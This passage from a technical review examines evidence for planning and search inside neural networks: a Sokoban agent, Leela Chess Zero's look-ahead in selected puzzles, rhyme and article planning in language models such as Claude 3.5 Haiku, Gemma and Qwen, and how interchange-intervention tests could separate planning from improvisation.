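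The evidence for search in the strict sense is much weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and did not find one. The effect of thinking time also did not correlate with the number of positions that A* explores. In one level, the probe first showed a box moving down and right, but the network later changed this plan, which would fit a network that revises a single plan without comparing several. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network does not search, but their confidence is low because it might compare plans in a form that their probes missed.

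### Look-ahead in selected chess puzzles

Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, also in 2024. This network chooses a move in a single pass, without the external search that the full program adds. It is a 15-layer transformer in which each token position corresponds to a square on the board.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500. In each puzzle, Leela plays the first and third moves, and the opponent plays the second. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of Leela's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also discarded it if the smaller network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%, because the third move would then be hard to predict. The results therefore cover 2.5% of the original puzzles, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in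 every position.

For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that made the winning move bad but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the changed board into the run on the original board. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

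A probe could also identify the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from this square to the square of the first move. Removing that connection alone reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after the third move. Blocking them for that piece had an effect of at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

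The effects were also generally much stronger in puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square, usually because Leela sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. Such puzzles made up 83% of the selected set, up from 47% before the selection. An average over the selected set therefore overstates how strongly look-ahead would show up in puzzles with the original mix of moves.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divided the puzzles further by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square and Leela's next move landed elsewhere. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more when all three moves landed on one square. In two groups where the opponent replied on a different square, no single head had a strong effect. The look-ahead extended to the fifth move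 in some types of puzzle but barely in others. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though higher than for a random network, and Cruz suggests that looking this far ahead is near the network's limit.

Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz used 609 puzzles with an alternative line and reports that disrupting the squares relevant to one line often led the network to choose the other. This is closer to evidence of search, but a network with two separate heuristics, each favouring a different move, would also switch when one of them failed. The result shows that both lines can influence the choice, but not that the network computes where each line leads and compares the outcomes.

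Jenner and colleagues also kept only puzzles that Leela solves, so their results don't show what happens when it fails. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela gives the correct move only a residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails on these puzzles or works normally until something else overrides it. The phrase "learned priors override look-ahead" in the paper's subtitle points to the second explanation. If so, Leela computes a plan on these inputs but does not follow it, and a test based only on the final move would wrongly suggest that no look-ahead took place.

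### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead.

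*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes two further tests from the Anthropic study. In the first, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In the second, on a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word in 70% of cases.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. They suggest that either their tools missed some features or the network does not always plan. Adding a word tests only whether the network uses a plan present at the line break, so the 70% result cannot show which explanation is right. A network could follow the added word in most poems but form its own plan in only half of them.

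Activating both "rabbit" and "habit" at once is closer to search than storing one word. But the network may simply activate several rhyming words and use the most active one. To show search in the strict sense, researchers would need evidence that the network evaluates the candidates, for instance by how well a line could lead up to each.

### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out criteria for separating planning from improvisation, in which a network chooses each token only when it needs it. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

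- The feature directly promotes that token.
- Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature makes the output nonsensical.

Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote the rhyming line "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions, and the features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so there was no sign that the network had planned the rhyme.

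Nainani and colleagues then examined 60 short Python tasks that the network solves correctly. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. Planning accounts for 22% of all the tasks but 54% of the classified ones. They found no clear rule for when the network plans, and report that it switches between planning and improvising across similar tasks and even between successive tokens. As in the path-finding task, a researcher therefore has to classify each input together with the output the network has written so far.

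One planning case involves sorting a list by the second item in each entry. When the network was about to write the comma before the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that the rule would need. Suppressing this feature made the network close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the "1".

Another case shows that a feature can meet the criteria without being a plan. The task was to write a program that computes tetrahedral numbers, and suppressing a feature for the "2" in the formula made the network write a different, incorrect program. But the earliest feature that met the criteria was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instruction. The prompt had not yet named the number to compute, and a language model cannot use words that come later, so this feature cannot have been a plan for the formula. Suppressing it may have changed how the network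 processed the instruction, although later features could still carry a plan.

The version of the network without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for two incompatible formulas and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the features for the wrong formula made it write the correct one. This is evidence that the network has competing plans, but not that it evaluates them before choosing.

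### Choosing "a" or "an"

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) split planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a future word causes the network to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the network to produce earlier words that fit the future word. They call a network's behaviour planning only if it includes both.

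Their simplest task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", the network has to take the following word into account. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five were right on more than 80% of the sentences that need "a", but only the largest exceeded 80% on those that need "an". The two smallest always chose "a".

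Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned word. When they set these features to zero in sentences that a network had completed correctly, performance fell almost entirely on sentences that need "an". When they multiplied the features by five in sentences that it had got wrong, performance on "an" improved greatly. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a", which a network can get right by choosing the more common article, whether or not it represents the word that follows. Averaging over both articles would therefore hide the clearest result in the study.

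The experiments also suggest why the middle-sized networks often fail. When the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an". Strengthening the features that were active helped. These networks can evidently use the planned word, so the main problem may be that they often represent it too weakly.

The results were less positive for rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on 985 first lines of couplets, and the largest model found an exact rhyme for about 60% of them. They then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

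The words before the rhyme changed too, but with the same features strengthened, the models were about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones. The models therefore seemed to retain the rhyme sound without choosing the earlier words to lead up to it. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers found features for specific upcoming words. Strengthening these in ordinary prose sometimes led the larger models to write a suitable short phrase, such as "in the night".

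### Rhyme information at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, use the rhyme information stored at the line break. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyming word much better from the line break than from the first word of the next line.

Their causal test is close to an interchange intervention. They ran a network on two prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at the line break from one run into the other. They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from the prompt that supplied the activations. They used five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each pair and layer.

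In Gemma 3 27B, copying the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of completions at the best layer, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs, but five pairs are too few to show what makes a couplet easier to redirect. In every other model, the effect at the line break was close to zero. Copying the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most of these models, so they seem to use that word's activations while generating the second line.

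In its early layers, Gemma 3 27B also relied on the last word, but the information moved to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. When Ma and Rui changed only the information that these heads copied from the last word, the rhyme changed in 57% of completions.

This is good evidence that Gemma 3 27B stores rhyme information at the line break and uses it later. Storing the sound alone would be enough to produce this result, so it does not show that the network has chosen a particular word. Ma and Rui also did not test whether the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit it, as backward planning would require.

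In September 2026, Jacopin tested how far the Claude result extends to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a feature for a chosen word at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases. But the added word did not change the rhyme at the end of the line. The number of lines with the intended rhyme rose from 21 to 38, including lines in which the network wrote the added word. Among lines without that word, the number fell from 17 to 0.

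These experiments depended on finding the right features, so Jacopin also copied all the activations at the line break, in every layer, between poems that differed only in the last word before the break. The network switched to the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was large enough to detect a switch in 1.4% of lines. But it used only Gemma 2 2B, which gave the expected rhyme in only about 28% of these lines when nothing was copied, so even if the copying had worked perfectly, the rate could not have come close to the 70% reported for Claude.

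One of the three explanations Jacopin considers is that planning appears only in larger models. The Gemma 3 results fit this, because the effect at the line break was absent at 12 billion parameters and present at 27 billion. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 70B did not show the effect.

Alternatively, the small models may plan in a form that the feature-based methods miss. The swap of all the activations makes this less likely, at least for a plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, but it does not rule out a plan stored elsewhere.

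The simplest explanation is that these models improvise, choosing the rhyme only when they reach it, though Jacopin points out that this is inferred from a failure to find a plan. He describes the planning site as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

### Interchange tests for planning and search

In an IIA test for Sokoban, the variable could be the direction in which a box will leave its square. The researcher would copy its value from another level instead of setting it with a probe. The high-level model would also need a rule for directions that would trap the box in the base level. Otherwise, a failed swap could mean either that the network did not make the move because it was bad or that the alignment was wrong.

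The output rule is harder to write for chess. The patching experiments measured how much less likely the correct move became, but did not predict which move would replace it. A high-level model could store the third move and use a chess engine to find the first move that best prepares for it. The researcher should use discriminating pairs and report results separately for puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square, other puzzles, and ordinary positions.

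When testing the choice between "a" and "an", the source's own answer should differ from the answer predicted after the swap. If the base calls for "a biologist" and the source for "an accountant", the predicted answer is "an", which is also the source's own answer, so the swap might have copied only the article. The researcher could instead use a source that ends in "is known as the", where the next word is "accountant". Copying the planned word into the base should still produce "an", which is neither input's own answer. Sentences that need "a" and those that need "an" should have separate scores.

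Rhymes pose the same problem, because the rhyme predicted after a swap is also the source's own answer. One solution is a prompt that specifies what kind of word should end the second line. Suppose the base's first line ends in "house" and its prompt asks for an animal, so the answer is "mouse". The source's first line ends in "boat" and its prompt asks for a garment, so the answer is "coat". The result of a swap at the line break would then depend on what the network stores there.

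| What the swap transfers | Expected last word |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | mouse |
| The rhyme sound | goat |
| The finished word | coat |

Copying all the activations could also transfer the request for a garment, so an output of "coat" would be ambiguous. Learning an alignment for the rhyme sound alone would avoid this, if the researcher tested it on new rhymes. Repeating the swaps for many couplets, using each as both base and source, would show whether the network plans in some poems and improvises in others.

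None of these tests would establish search in the strict sense, even with an IIA of 1. The high-level model would also need variables for the competing plans, their predicted outcomes and their values. The researcher would have to change the predicted outcome of one plan, then check that its value changes and that the network switches plans only if the new value is below that of the alternative. Lowering the score of one move and seeing the network choose another would not be enough, because any network that picks its highest-scoring move would do that.
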